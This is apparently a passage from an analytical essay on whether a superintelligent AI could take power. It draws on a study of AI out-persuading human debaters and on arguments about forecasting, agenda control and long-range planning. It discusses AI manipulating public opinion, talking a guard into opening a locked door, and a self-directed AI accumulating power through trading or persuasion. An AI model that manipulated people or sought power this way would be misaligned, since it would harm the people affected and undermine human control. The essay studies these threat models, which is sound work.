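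The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for every group except the random laypeople. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the proposals by vote. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
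|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

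The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the human's group. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI average, though the study's main method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average.

The systems won largely by writing more. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation predicted the average persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89.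 Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

This R² describes 13 averages, so it doesn't mean that anyone could predict how a particular participant would respond. The systems won without such predictions, as the example of the million readers suggests. The experiments show that AI can shift average opinion without precise, long-term control over any one person. Heninger and Johnson argued that a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, and that may well be true of this kind of control.

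The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. This fits the commenter's point that influence over a chaotic system needs constant renewal. An AI could talk to people again, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

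The participants were also paid to read and reply, and nobody argued the other side. A real campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of a voter's attention, and its opponents might use equally persuasive AI. The study covers only text conversations between strangers, so it doesn't show that AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a politician speaking in person.

### Persuasion against self-interest

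Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would have no meaningful lead in geopolitical forecasting, and in the same essay they predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They criticised earlier persuasion tests because people who agreed with the AI gave up nothing, or only a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment is open to the same criticism. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from opinions to actions, but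 donating part of a £1 bonus is barely acting against one's interests in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor meant.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, which replied to their essay before this study came out, says that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most debates against humans when it had personal information about its opponents, and cases linking chatbots to suicides. The debates tested opinions rather than the kind of acts the prediction covers. The suicides are such acts, but the cases don't show how a trained human would have compared, or even that the chatbot was the cause. The prediction therefore remains open.

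Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could persuade people to act against their own interests, but this limit may matter less for politics than it seems to. A voter gives up almost nothing by voting for a different party, and many people can't easily tell which party would serve their interests. An AI would need that kind of persuasion to get a guard to open a locked door, but mostly not to win an election.

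### Making outcomes easier to predict

Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay describes how experts play pinball, a game in which tiny differences in the ball's path soon grow large. They keep the ball where the flippers can control it instead of trying to forecast its whole path. People use contracts, laws and fixed procedures in a similar way. A company that signs a ten-year supply contract no longer needs to forecast the market price, provided the supplier stays in business and the courts enforce the contract.

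Control over the order of decisions can be enough. Suppose a committee of three must choose between plans A, B and C, and its members rank them as follows:

- first member: A, B, C
- second member: B, C, A
- third member: C, A, B

Suppose a committee has three voting members and a chair who has no vote but sets the order of the votes. Two members prefer plan A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the chair wants A, the committee can vote first on B against C, which B wins, and then on A against B, which A wins. Starting with A against C would lead to B, and starting with A against B would lead to C. The chair can therefore choose the winner, although someone who knew all three members' rankings but not the order of the votes couldn't predict it. This works only if the members vote for the plan they prefer each time, without thinking ahead to the next vote.

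The chair, however, already has power. An outsider who knew the members' preferences equally well couldn't set the agenda, just as a superintelligence without money, legal authority or allies couldn't impose a contract on anyone. Control over outcomes can help an agent keep or extend its power, but the agent has to get its initial power some other way. It might do so through trading profits or persuasion, subject to the limits above.

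### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of AI focus too much on intelligence. They argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects. They attribute people's growing power to technology and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI's help. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they don't assume that more capable AI will become more powerful. They look to institutions and incentives to prevent that.

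*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence and power have historically gone together. The world's most powerful people may not be its cleverest, but they hire clever people, so intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. The reply also objects to always comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. For years after he lost to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human added nothing to the computer's play.

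Narayanan replies that most tasks aren't like chess. In his slides on the essay, he distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks with intrinsic limits, such as writing, and tasks limited by knowledge, such as medical research. More computation directly helps only with the first kind. This is plausible for politics, where missing information and slow feedback matter a lot, but the persuasion experiments show that speed can give AI a large advantage even in a task unlike chess.

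The two sides also assume different things about control. It makes sense to count AI systems' abilities as part of people's power as long as people decide what the systems do, but the abilities of a system that pursued its own goals would count against people. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison assumes that the AI is helping people, so it can't by itself show that they would stay in control.

### Long-range planning

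The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept that AI could become far more capable than people in many fields, but doubt that it would gain much from long-range plans. They compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. The second firm's advantage would have to come from long-term strategy, since both can use AI for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design.

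Barak and Edelman expect this advantage to be small because sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones by less the further ahead they look, as happens with the weather. If strategy works the same way, extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves would be especially fragile, because one surprise could ruin it.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from Swedish men's army entrance examinations. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

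This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the scores cover only the human range and someone may fail to become a chief executive for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job. The same data also show that chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. That doesn't prove that ability causes success, but we wouldn't expect it if ability made no difference to leadership.

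The argument from forecasting is stronger, but it applies mainly to plans that someone has to settle in advance. An agent that revises its plan as it goes can pursue a distant goal through a series of short-term decisions. Money and technology also accumulate, so modest gains this year can make larger ones possible next year even if nobody can forecast that far ahead.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation, writing that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* replies that a person is still better at getting a bone from a dog than another dog would be, for instance because a person can distract the dog. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support the commenter, at least for short text conversations.

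The strongest part of Barak and Edelman's case still holds despite these replies. A persuasive chatbot or a trading program does short-range work, and people can use one for their own ends. If both firms have such tools, the AI-run firm gains only to the extent that the human-run firm slows its own AI down or misuses it. In the earlier example, where errors doubled every two days, a firm that waited a week for its chief executive's approval would let a 1% error grow to 11%, while a firm that made corrections daily would keep it below 1.5%. Such a delay could hurt the firm in trading or cyberattacks, but it would hardly matter for a merger or a ten-year investment.
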